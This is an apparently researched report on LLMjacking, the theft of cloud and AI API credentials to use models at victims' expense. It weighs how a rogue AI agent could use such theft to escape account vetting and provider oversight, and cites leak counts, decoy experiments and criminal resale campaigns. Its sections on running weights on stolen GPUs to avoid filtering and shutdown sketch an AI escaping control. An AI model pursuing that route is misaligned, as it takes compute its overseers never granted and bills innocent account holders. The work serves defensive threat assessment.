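# Stolen cloud credentials and LLMjacking as a source of free compute for rogue AI agents

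## Cloud accounts, keys and the checks made on new customers

Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour, and AI developers sell the use of their models by the request. Before selling anything, they check who the customer is, whether it can pay, and sometimes what it wants the capacity for. This account vetting is one of the few points where somebody could refuse computing power to a rogue agent, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, whatever its goal. Such an agent has no passport and may have no bank card or phone, but it might avoid the checks by using the account of a customer who has already passed them.

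Criminals already steal credentials, the secrets a service uses to verify who is calling it, and run up usage on the victims' accounts. Since 2024 security companies have reported a form of this theft aimed at access to AI models, known as LLMjacking. The thieves in those reports are people, motivated mostly by money. Whether an AI agent could do the same, and how much compute it would gain, depends partly on how cloud accounts work.

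### How a cloud account works

An account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has an owner, called the root user, who can do anything in it. The owner creates further users for staff and programs and gives each a set of permissions. For example, one user may be allowed to start machines, while another can only read certain files. A person or program can also temporarily take on a role, which is a separate set of permissions.

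People log in with a password, while programs use an access key, a pair of strings (an identifier and a secret) that authenticates each request. AWS, in *Secure access keys*, warns that anyone holding a customer's keys "has the same level of access to your AWS resources that you do". A root user's key gives access to the whole account, while the key of a user who may only read one folder gives read access to that folder alone. Either kind works until somebody manually revokes it.

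AWS recommends temporary credentials instead. These include a session token that expires, so a leaked copy soon stops working, but a thief can use it until then. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), an article on findings by Google and its incident-response business Mandiant, describes a group that tricked visitors to a fake portal into pasting data containing an active token. The token let the group bypass the password and the second login factor, because the victim had already completed both.

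An API key is a narrower credential that works for one service, here usually an AI developer's paid models. Its holder can use it to send requests to those models, but not to start machines. The developer charges the requests to the account that the key belongs to.

All of these credentials let software call a service with no person present, so a call from an AI agent looks much like any other. The provider checks that the secret is correct and that the permissions cover the request. These checks identify the account but not who is using the key. AWS lets account owners restrict a key to expected networks or require a second factor for sensitive operations, but owners have to set up these limits.

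A key's worth also depends on the account's quota and on billing after use. A quota is the most of a resource that an account may use before the provider approves more. *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains that AWS sets default quotas when a customer opens an account, separately for each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), and that a request above the quota fails. AWS charges for machines by running time and for hosted models by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. In 2024 the security company Sysdig gave the price of Anthropic's model Claude 2 as $0.008 per 1,000 tokens sent and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens received. Because AWS bills after use, a thief needs no money to begin, and the account's owner may first learn of the theft from the bill.

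### What a new customer has to pass

AWS publishes each step of its sign-up procedure. The table also includes the checks made later, when a customer asks for more capacity or a particular model.

| When | Check | What the customer meets |
|---|---|---|
| Start of sign-up | Email | An address for the root user; AWS's European Sovereign Cloud sends a code to it |
| Account information | Contact or business details | A choice of personal or business account, contact details, acceptance of the customer agreement |
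| Payment setup | Payment method | A valid card or other method and a billing address |
| Identity verification | Phone | A number that can receive a code, sometimes with a CAPTCHA |
| Activation | Final clearance | A wait of minutes, or up to 24 hours |
| Opening of the account | Starting quotas | Default limits in each region |
| Later, on request | Quota increase | A separate request for each region, with a description of the intended use |
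| Before using some hosted models | Model-access request | Automatic approval, or a short form for some models from outside developers |

AWS does not let a customer continue past the payment step without a valid payment method, and it opens no services until activation is complete. In India, AWS also asks for the card's security code and makes a test charge of two rupees, which it later refunds. The customer's bank may also require a one-time password.

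AWS's published sign-up steps establish little more than that the customer can receive email, answer a phone and present a working card. None of them requires an identity document, except possibly the "additional verification" that an India-based account may face, and customers enter their own contact and business details. AWS may well screen sign-ups in ways it does not publish. Other clouds, AI developers and companies that rent out GPUs (the chips that run AI models) set their own checks, which may be stricter or looser.

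Providers ask about purpose later, when a customer requests more capacity, and new customers encounter these questions most with GPU machines. According to an answer to *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?* on AWS re:Post, AWS's public question-and-answer site, new accounts start with a quota of zero for the P family of GPU machines, and the quota grows as the customer uses the account. A guide from TU Delft ICT Innovation, at the Dutch technical university, shows a quota of zero for the G family of GPU machines and gives the usual wait for an increase as less than one working day. A user in India reported on AWS re:Post that a new account allowed only one virtual processor, when even a small general-purpose machine needed two. AWS counts one p6-b200.48xlarge, a large GPU server, as 192 virtual processors. These accounts are consistent with one another, but they are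 individual experiences, and AWS can change its defaults at any time.

Hosted models were far easier to reach than GPUs, at least in 2024. Sysdig reported an initial quota for Claude 2 of 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and called the access request "more of a speed bump for attackers rather than a blocker". On those figures, a new customer with no GPU quota could still use one of the better models of the day at that rate. Thieves have since learned to make the access requests themselves. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder with a long-term access key was first refused, then raised its own permissions and completed the model-access requirements.

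Governments have begun to add checks on access to the largest amounts of computing power. On 19 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, explained in the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips it exports will give users located in or controlled from China or certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips by their usual rating. Suppliers must also ask whether the customers of foreign data centres belong to that group, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule concerns chip suppliers and large data centres, and does not change the checks on ordinary sign-ups.

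### LLMjacking and its name

LLMjacking means using someone else's paid or self-hosted language model without permission, usually through a stolen credential. The word dates from 6 May 2024, when Brucato's *LLMjacking* (2024) described an attack that his colleagues at Sysdig had found the month before. Sysdig's *What is LLMjacking?* (2026) says the company's own research team coined the term and spelled it as one word so that it would be searchable and nobody would confuse it with "LLM attack" or "cloud jacking". IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* says only that Sysdig "claims to have coined" it.

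LLMjacking may be older than its name. Thieves commonly run stolen keys through a reverse proxy, a program that forwards many users' requests through a pool of accounts. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* dates the program from which these proxies apparently derive to 11 April 2023, a year before Sysdig's discovery. A proxy works just as well with keys its owner has paid for, so the date shows only that the tool was available.

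Cryptojacking, an older crime, uses other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency and, like LLMjacking, leaves the victims with the bill. Its costs build up gradually, whereas LLMjacking "can generate large spikes in fraudulent cloud charges in a matter of hours", according to Google, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

Definitions of LLMjacking vary slightly. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) uses the word for the illicit use of a model through compromised credentials. A later Sysdig definition also includes exposed endpoints, meaning model servers that answer anyone who finds them. IT Brew reports one such case, in which an attack tool used a model that its owner ran with the program Ollama and had left on the open internet without a login. The tool needed no stolen credentials, and no provider had vetted anyone. CrowdStrike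 uses a separate term, "cost harvesting", for attackers who run up a victim's bill to do damage. A rogue agent seeking compute would have little reason to do that, and some reason to keep the bill small.

### Hosting, model access and rented GPUs

For an agent, "free compute" can mean access to a paid AI service, cloud machines with AI chips, or cloud machines without them. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports Google's finding that attackers steal access to both paid AI services and cloud computing resources.

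An agent's program, the code around the model, can run on ordinary hosting. It stores notes, operates tools, sends text to the model and acts on the reply. A small machine without a GPU is often enough, and the agent can start one with an access key that has permission to do so. But the program can do very little without a model to call.

Model access is the ability to send requests to a model that a provider runs. An API key from an AI developer gives this directly. A cloud access key can also give it if the cloud provider hosts models, as AWS does through Bedrock. If the agent's own model is sold to the public, a stolen key would let the agent keep using it at the account holder's expense. Otherwise, the agent would have to use a different one.

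Rented GPUs are cloud machines with AI chips, on which the renter can run its own model weights. Weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. A stolen credential gives the agent only the hardware, so it must supply the weights itself, using either a set that a developer has published openly or a copy stolen from a developer that keeps them private. Stealing that copy would probably be harder than stealing the credential.

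An agent that relies on access to a provider's model has to send every request to the provider's machines in a form the model can process, and the provider can slow the traffic, filter it or close the account. The requests may still go unread. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records which user called which model and from what address, but not the text of the request. An account owner who wants the text has to switch on separate logging in Bedrock. In 2024, Sysdig collected prompts through such logging and used the names in one student's project to place a user of stolen credentials at a university in Russia.

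A cloud company sees much less when an agent runs model weights on rented GPUs. The company knows what type of machine is running, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, and it can switch the machine off. But requests to the model can stay inside the machine, so the company doesn't receive them and has no filter between the agent and the model. The agent still needs a cloud company, but if it keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere, it can look for another provider after a shutdown.

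The theft of $100,000 of GPU time is a much worse loss of control than the theft of $100,000 of tokens, though the victim's bill is the same. Most of the published evidence on LLMjacking concerns model access. Help Net Security reports that Google lists "GPU hardware provisioning" among the thieves' aims, but nearly all the detailed cases are about tokens.

The compute a rogue agent could gain from stolen credentials depends first on how many working keys are exposed and how much compute each one yields. The human campaigns since 2024 are the best guide to that yield. Both figures matter little unless agents can find and use credentials without help, so any estimate of total compute must first establish how well they can. Detection and revocation then determine the credential lifetime, which is the time from a thief's first use of a credential to the loss of access. Judging how far theft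 defeats account vetting requires all of this information.

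## Estimating how many usable keys are exposed

GitGuardian, which sells searches for leaked credentials, counted 28,649,024 new credentials in public code during 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Only a small part of that total would give an AI agent any compute, because many of the credentials open a database or a messaging service, and many no longer work.

To get from such a total to the number of keys a thief could use, an assessor has to:

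1. count the strings that look like credentials;
2. remove duplicates, since one key often sits in several files;
3. test what remains, and keep the keys that the provider still accepts;
4. keep only the keys whose accounts can call a model or start a GPU machine.

Published figures cover the number of exposed keys well and the number of duplicates fairly well, but only a few datasets include tests of whether the keys worked. There is one good measurement of model access, covering Google keys that give access to Gemini models, and a much smaller one from stolen data. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many keys have GPU permissions, perhaps partly because a researcher cannot easily learn what a stranger's key is allowed to do without using it.

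### Public code

Developers often type keys into code that they then upload to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019) was the first large study of these leaks. Meli, McNiece and Reaves searched new uploads for nearly six months, from October 2017 to April 2018, and scanned a snapshot of 13% of GitHub's open-source projects. They looked for 15 kinds of API credential and four kinds of private key, all with a distinctive format.

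The search produced 575,456 strings, of which 201,642 were unique. For AWS, it produced 26,395 access key identifiers, of which 4,648 were unique. An identifier is useless without its secret key, but in the new uploads, at least 80% of the files with an identifier also contained what looked like the secret key.

Meli and colleagues called a string "valid" if it had the right format and looked random. For ethical reasons they never tried using one, so the number of working keys among the 4,648 is unknown. From a manual review of 240 strings, they estimated that 89% of all the strings they found were sensitive rather than test data. After 16 days, 81% of the strings were still on GitHub, but some of those keys may no longer have worked, because an owner can revoke a key without deleting the text.

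The study predates the market for AI developers' API keys. GitGuardian reports that 1,275,105 credentials for AI services leaked in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. These included 113,000 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The fastest growth in this broad category was in tools built around models, such as web search and workflow software, and a key for one of those may not give access to a language model.

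GitGuardian's total of 1.28 million is also hard to reconcile with another of its figures. The company could tie 55.4% of all leaked credentials to a specific provider, and 3.4% of those, or roughly 540,000, were for AI services. The rest of the 1.28 million may be credentials that its software judged from context to be AI-related. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in large numbers, though it describes its filters in some detail and reprocessed its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable. Its headline figures are not counts of working keys, because it counts some kinds of credential by their format alone and others only if they worked when they first appeared.

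GitGuardian does report what share of credentials worked for one group, those in configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Of the 24,008 unique credentials it found in such files on public GitHub, 2,117 (8.8%) worked. If the same share held for all AI-service credentials, between about 48,000 and 112,000 of those leaked in 2025 would have worked when GitGuardian found them. This is only a rough guide, since many of the MCP credentials were for databases and search tools, and AI developers' keys may stay valid for a longer or shorter time.

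Counts of tested keys can be far smaller. *I scanned every package on PyPi and found 57 live AWS keys* covers the main public library of Python packages. Meli and colleagues, by comparison, found thousands of AWS identifiers on GitHub.

Keys from earlier years add to the supply. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Because the set included only working credentials, these percentages can't be applied to the raw count for 2022. The set also covers all kinds of services, and few people had AI API keys in 2022.

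Attackers do use old keys. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a group that used AWS access keys to enter a victim's systems in late 2025. Investigators suspect the keys first leaked in 2022 through a breach at a password-management company.

### Google keys that came to open Gemini

Google API keys were the most common find in the 2019 study, with 85,311 unique examples. Exposing them was mostly harmless at the time. The keys mainly identified which project Google should bill, so Google told developers they were not secret, and websites put them in plain view to display a map, for instance.

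Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when a developer switched on Gemini for a Google Cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted API keys began to work for Gemini too, including any already published on a website. Google sent no warning, and new keys were unrestricted by default.

Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials. The company scanned the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 Google keys that Gemini accepted. Some belonged to banks and security companies, and at least one belonged to Google. The Google-owned key had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

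This is the best published count of keys a thief could use, because Truffle tested that the keys both worked and gave access to a model service. According to Willison (2026), the test was a request for the list of available models. It showed that Gemini would accept the key, but not how much the account could spend or how fast.

The true number was probably higher, since Common Crawl holds only part of the web and no phone apps. The security company Quokka found over 35,000 unique Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access*, though some of those keys may not open Gemini.

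The count dates from late 2025, and many of the 2,863 keys may no longer work. Truffle reported the problem in November 2025, and Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended. In December, Google reclassified it as a bug, obtained the full list of keys and began to block exposed keys from Gemini. The case shows that a provider can turn thousands of harmless strings into credentials by changing what they give access to, even if no new keys leak.

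### Infected computers and poisoned packages

Thieves also take keys from people's computers using infostealers, malware that copies the logins, session tokens and keys saved on a machine. Criminals sell the stolen data in bulk. In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta, which sells protection against stolen logins, examines one such collection that a seller released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It held data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

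Okta found 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a summary of the same research, reports "dozens" of valid keys, which suggests more than 24.

Session tokens were much more common. The machines held 561 unique login tokens for Anthropic, of which 164 had not expired on the day of the release. There were 9,213 unexpired tokens for Google, but a Google login also covers email, documents and other services, so this number is a poor measure of access to AI. Okta relied on expiry dates to judge the session tokens, so its counts may include some that providers had already cancelled. A token for a chat website is also less convenient for an agent than an API key, because the agent has to operate the site as a person would.

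The seller gave this collection away to attract subscribers. Paying customers may well receive fresher data with more working keys, so 24 in 5,871 is probably a low estimate for infostealers in general.

Developers' machines are richer targets. In a package compromise, an attacker adds malicious code to software that other programmers install, and the code collects credentials from each machine it reaches. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen in one such attack, Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through npm, the main package library for JavaScript. The attack collected 294,842 strings from 6,943 machines. Only 33,185 of the strings were unique, and at least 3,760 of those still worked when GitGuardian analysed them.

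These are the most complete published counts from strings to working credentials. About one in nine of the unique credentials worked, or one in 78 of the strings. Some owners had presumably revoked their keys before GitGuardian ran its tests, so the thieves may have had more working ones at first. The credentials were for many kinds of service. At least 1,172 of the 3,760 were for the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab, and GitGuardian does not say how many of the others gave access to a model or a GPU machine.

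In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. A computer that runs LiteLLM is likely to hold several AI API keys, so the keys exposed in this attack probably included a larger share with model access than those exposed in Shai-Hulud 2. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks that credentials from Shai-Hulud and a similar attack called Miasma could supply resellers of model access for years. That depends on how many owners replace their keys.

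### Badly configured applications

Some keys leak because owners accidentally expose private systems to the open internet. GitGuardian searched for systems that anyone could read without logging in, looking at privately run GitLab servers, which store code, and Docker registries, which store packaged applications. It found 80,000 credentials in them, of which about 10,000 worked. Cloud credentials worked more often than average, at 47% on the GitLab servers and 60% in the Docker registries. GitGuardian says this is because these systems are closer to software in daily use, so their keys have to work.

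One faulty service can also expose many customers at once. The company Smithery hosts more than 3,000 MCP servers, and GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw there that gave access to the API keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian reported it to Smithery.

Credentials are even more common in companies' private code. GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2% of its customers' internal repositories (projects' code folders), compared with 5.6% of public repositories. An AI agent working on a company's internal code can read it, whereas an outside thief normally cannot.

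Google Cloud reports that 21% of the intrusions into large cloud and online-software systems that Google's Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025 began with stolen credentials, 7% with a bad configuration and 3% with a compromised software package. Most of those intruders wanted data, so people who steal compute may favour other routes.

The table sets the main counts side by side.

| Where | Strings found | Unique | Worked when tested | Confirmed to open a model service |
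|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub, 2017–2018 (Meli and colleagues) | 575,456 | 201,642 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Public GitHub, AI services, 2025 (GitGuardian) | 1,275,105 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| MCP configuration files, 2025 (GitGuardian) | Not given | 24,008 | 2,117 | Not given |
| Machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 (GitGuardian) | 294,842 | 33,185 | At least 3,760 | Not given |
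| Open GitLab servers and Docker registries (GitGuardian) | 80,000 | Not given | About 10,000 | Not given |
| Google keys on web pages, 2025 (Leon) | Not given | Not given | 2,863 | 2,863 |
| Infostealer data, August 2026 (Okta) | Not given | Not given | 24 AI API keys | Not given separately |

The rows cannot be added up because the same key may sit in a public repository, on a developer's laptop and in a criminal's collection, and because the dates differ by years. On this evidence, thousands of keys with model access were exposed at the same time in late 2025. A figure in the tens of thousands is plausible, but it assumes that the share of working keys in one group of credentials also applies to another.

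### How quickly thieves pick up decoy keys

A usable key is less useful to a newcomer if others already have it. Researchers measure how quickly others find exposed keys by planting decoys, which are real AWS keys that give access to nothing of value and raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes an early test in which the first attack came one minute after a key was posted to GitHub.

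Two later experiments compared keys planted in different places. The security company Clutch planted AWS keys on code sites, package libraries and forums, and Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) summarises the results. Another firm, Cybenari, ran a similar test, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest access Cybenari recorded in each place.

| Place | Clutch's result (Help Net Security) | Cybenari's fastest access (ThreatDown) |
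|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | 127 seconds |
| PyPI | Within hours | 119 seconds |
| npm | Never used | Under 60 seconds |
| Docker Hub (shared packaged applications) | Within minutes | 6.9 days |
| Pastebin (shared text) | Within hours | 50 minutes |
| GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit | 1 to 5 days | Not listed |
| Ordinary web server | Not tested | 47 hours |

The experiments had similar results on GitHub but conflicting results on npm and Docker Hub. With few keys in each place, one active scanner could account for the difference. The safest interpretation is that somebody watches GitHub all the time, and that a key exposed elsewhere may first be used anywhere from a minute to several days later.

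The first use of an exposed key is often not misuse, however. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put AWS keys in 75 GitHub repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first use came after six minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, but 126 uses came from a single operation that only checked whether the keys worked, and another eight came from a secret-scanning program. Only one visitor, who used keys from two repositories five times, looked at what the account contained, including its machines. Codatus is developing a product that warns owners when a repository becomes public, so a result that makes the danger look smaller goes against its commercial interest, which is some reason to trust it.

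Hiding a leaked key does little good. In the same experiment, 38 of the 139 uses came after Codatus had made the repository private again.

Keys on exposed AI servers attracted more determined visitors. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher ran such a server for five days in May 2026 with decoy AWS keys on it. Six times, somebody used a key roughly 30 to 105 seconds after a visitor had read it, and a seventh time after 37 minutes. These delays are measured from when a thief read the key, so they are not comparable with delays measured from when the owner published it. Some of the machines that used the keys had never contacted the server, which suggests that the thieves shared them. Thieves were still trying one of the keys 17 hours after the server had closed.

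One visitor spent six minutes checking which services its key could reach, and tried storage, email and text messaging, but no AI models. But Permiso, a cloud security company, saw other thieves of AWS keys add Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, to the services they tried first. Those had previously been email, computing and account permissions.

In August 2026, somebody stole decoy temporary AWS credentials and then sent 19 requests to models on Bedrock from the same machine in Tokyo, according to the security blog rud.is (2026). The thief's list of target files included those where AI tools keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

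Thieves may be more active than experiments with decoys suggest. In an earlier investigation, Unit 42 concluded that one attacker could probably recognise AWS account numbers that turned up repeatedly and would skip them. These experiments also used AWS keys, so they do not show how fast thieves pick up an AI developer's API key. The nearest evidence comes from real incidents. Unit 42 reports that in some of them, attackers were using stolen credentials in a resale service within minutes.

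Ordinary scripts can do all this harvesting, and whether AI agents can do it unaided is a separate question. If an agent did find a key on GitHub, several thieves would often be using the same key. Their spending would increase the bill and make the theft easier to notice, so it could cause the agent to lose access.

### Model servers that need no key

Searches for model servers left open without a login are common. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported that decoy servers received many requests asking the question in his title. He thought the senders were looking for models that anyone could query, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

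A count of open servers should stay separate from any count of keys, because an open server has no credential to revoke. The owner ends the access by adding a login or taking the server offline. The compute available also depends on the owner's hardware, not on an account's quota as it does with a stolen key.

An open proxy holds its owner's paid API key and forwards requests to an AI developer, so a stranger who finds the proxy can use the key without seeing it. Open proxies belong in the count of open servers because the stranger has stolen no credential. But as with a stolen key, the developer bills the owner's account and can cut that account off.

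## What the LLMjacking campaigns of 2024 to 2026 did

The first attack to be called LLMjacking targeted a website running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, with a security hole publicly known since 2021. According to Sysdig, which reported the attack in May 2024, the thieves broke into the site's server through the hole, copied the cloud credentials they found there and used them to enter an AWS account, where they tried to access Anthropic's Claude models.

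They also had a script that checked stolen credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the model-hosting services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a synthetic speech service. Without sending real prompts, the script tested what each credential could reach and how large its quota was. Where possible, it also checked whether the account kept a record of prompts.

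Sysdig saw these checks in the account's logs and found the script itself. It also saw requests from software that identified itself as a reverse proxy, and inferred that the thieves meant to sell access. The inference is reasonable, but Sysdig reported no sale or buyer, and friends sharing stolen keys would leave much the same traces. Sysdig also suggested that the thieves might want to extract the models' training data, but gave no evidence for this. It did not say when the thieves lost access, and its estimate of the daily cost was a worst case calculated from quotas and prices.

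### Role-play and users in blocked countries

Sysdig then spent several months watching how thieves used models on Bedrock, and published the results in September 2024. It counted more than 85,000 requests. Most days had a few hundred, but 61,000 arrived within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July.

Sysdig described this as a tenfold increase in requests during July. Those two days account for about nine-tenths of the total, so the increase may have come from one or two heavy users and is weak evidence that more people were stealing access. Sysdig also reported that the number of internet addresses involved doubled over the first half of 2024. This is somewhat better evidence of growth, although one thief can use many addresses.

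About 95% of the prompts were for role-play, in which a person chats with the model as if it were a fictional character. Most of these conversations were sexual. English was the main language, at 80%, followed by Korean at 10%. Role-players often use SillyTavern, a program that supplies the characters but not the model, so each user needs separate access to a model. Sysdig says a market has grown up to provide that access through paid accounts, free trials and stolen credentials.

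Among the other uses, one person asked Claude for help with a picture puzzle, and others had it read the text in images, mostly adult ones. One user had a model write a program to query Claude 3 Opus, an expensive model at the time, repeatedly and unattended. The program was to discard any reply that looked like a refusal, try again and save the other replies to files. This is the closest example Sysdig saw in 2024 to how a rogue agent might use stolen access, though a person had asked for the program.

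The student whom Sysdig traced to a Russian university was using Claude for a project on a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sysdig believes the student reached the model through a bot hosted abroad, which passed the prompts to the stolen account. It saw many other prompts in Russian, but only the student's contained enough detail to establish the sender's location. Like a rogue agent, the student would have been blocked by the ordinary checks, but avoided them by using an account that somebody else had stolen.

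In the spring the thieves had used whatever models the account owner had already switched on, but by September they were trying to switch on more. One request, for a model from AI21 Labs, succeeded. Their attempts to submit the form describing a customer's intended use failed with errors, so the form was still some obstacle at that point, if only because the thieves had not learned how to fill it in.

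In October 2024 Permiso published a study of a decoy AWS account. It had leaked the account's key on GitHub and turned on prompt logging. Over two days, thieves made more than 75,000 successful requests to models, nearly all for sexual role-play and some involving the abuse of children. Permiso concluded from the content that whoever held the key was running a role-play service for other people. That conclusion is better supported than Sysdig's in May because Permiso could read the conversations, but it is still an inference from the prompts, since Permiso did not find the service's customers.

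Both studies probably overstate the share of role-play. Many thieves check whether an account records prompts, and Sysdig says that some avoided accounts that did, while others turned the recording off. Researchers could read only the prompts of thieves who did not check or did not mind being recorded. Thieves who use a stolen model for fraud or hacking have more reason to check than those who chat with a fictional character.

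### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented group from this period is one that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. It used stolen API keys for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft said the group collected customers' credentials that had been exposed publicly, built software that used them, and resold access along with instructions for getting past the models' safeguards. People used this access to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

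Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

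Microsoft sorted the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Microsoft itself seized the website and revoked the stolen keys, but its description of who ran the group is an allegation in a civil suit. By the end of February 2025, the suit had led to a court order and the loss of the website. Microsoft was preparing to refer members to the police in several countries but had announced no arrests.

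This kind of legal action depends on finding a person or property that a court can reach. Microsoft could seize the website because it had a registered domain name, and it could pursue the defendants because they were people. An agent that had bought access from the group would have lost its supplier, but the court's order would not have applied to the agent.

### A shop supplied by open servers

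A year later, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) described a trade that could get much of its supply without stolen keys. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Between December 2025 and January 2026 the company ran decoy servers that looked like model servers left open by mistake, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions.

Cohen and Fogel divide the operation into three stages. Automated programs first search the internet for open model servers and for open servers that connect models to other tools. Machines linked to an online shop then check which models are available and how good their replies are. Finally, the shop, which calls itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway", sells access to models from more than 30 providers. It advertises on Discord and Telegram, takes cryptocurrency and PayPal, and rents its machines from a host in the Netherlands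 that has ignored thousands of abuse complaints.

Pillar recorded the searches and tests directly, and anyone could see the shop, but the evidence that one operation covered all three stages is circumstantial. The shop's tests usually came two to eight hours after a public scan had found a server. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the operators may have run their own searches or read the results of other people's.

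Cohen and Fogel attribute the shop to a person who goes by "Hecker", because that name appeared in the greeting on its administration page. The shop also shared technical records with another online service, which people had publicly accused of attacking its competitors. The records may link the shop to that business, but none of this evidence identifies the person behind the alias. Cohen and Fogel call the campaign the first of its kind to be attributed, although Microsoft had already named four people it accused of reselling stolen access.

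Pillar Security says in a longer report that the 35,000 sessions came from several attackers over 40 days, so they were not all the shop's work. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign, whose operators seemed more interested in getting into companies' internal systems than in using their models.

It is also unclear how the shop got access to all the models it sold. An open server usually runs a model with published weights, so it cannot supply private models such as Claude. To sell those, the shop would need open proxies or customer-service chatbots that pass requests to a paid account, or stolen keys, or accounts obtained in some other way. Pillar found that attackers were targeting companies' chatbots, which fits the first explanation. The shop was still open when Cohen and Fogel published their findings on 28 January 2026.

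### Thieves and resellers divide the work

In CrowdStrike's case from May 2026, the intruder completed the model-access requirements and a burst of requests followed, which the provider's rate limits slowed. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* (2026) reports that many of the requests seemed to CrowdStrike to come from a reseller's customers, because they varied in length and asked for several models in several regions. The intruder also sent small, regular requests that only checked whether the service was working, as a business with customers waiting would.

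The most detailed account of the trade is *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant published on 2 November 2026. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, a Polish article, quotes Jamie Collier, an adviser in the group, as saying that the group had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now saw a real ecosystem. Google and Mandiant sell security services and learn about incidents mainly from companies that call them in, so part of the growth may come from more victims recognising the attacks. The cases were in finance, retail, technology and transport, on three continents.

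According to Google, some criminals now specialise in breaking into company accounts, while others run what it calls LLM Mixers. A mixer collects stolen access from many victims, forwards its subscribers' requests through it, and measures how much each subscriber uses. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that in one investigation Google watched two separate groups work together on the same victim's models. That case is direct evidence of the division of labour, but Google's wider claim about the market is a judgement drawn from several cases.

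Most of the thieves got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a login token or the key of a service account, which is an account meant for a program. One group collected API keys from public GitHub projects and tested them with requests too small to set off the owner's alarms. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 began with a badly configured service account key, then tried to create more API keys and switch on further AI services in the victim's projects. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had not been using AI services until the intruder turned them on. Resellers can therefore get model access through a company that has never bought any.

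Google published more about Jet Night than about any other mixer. Jet Night offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, supposedly including the most advanced models. Google put the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. One thief who supplied Jet Night used a single victim's access to make over 500,000 calls to models in less than eight hours, leaving the victim with a very large bill.

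Google found a thief supplying Jet Night with stolen API keys, so at least part of its stock was stolen. Help Net Security reports that Google thinks Jet Night could make a profit at its price only by using stolen keys, but the price alone does not establish this, because similar resellers have found other ways to get cheap access. In July 2026 Willison wrote about an investigation by Matt Lenhard into such resellers, mostly in China, who abused free trials, sent requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, paid with stolen cards, or bought access legitimately and then had the bank reverse the payment.

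Jet Night announced several outages to its customers on Telegram. Google believes the outages happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys, which is likely but is an inference from the timing and the business model. If Google is right, revoking keys interrupts a mixer's service, though Google did not report that the business ended.

Another intruder set up a domain with a name resembling that of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the victim's model access to a different reseller. The reseller's customers used up the victim's quotas. The victim might have noticed the theft before the bill arrived, when its own requests began to fail.

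### Thieves who ran their own AI on victims' machines

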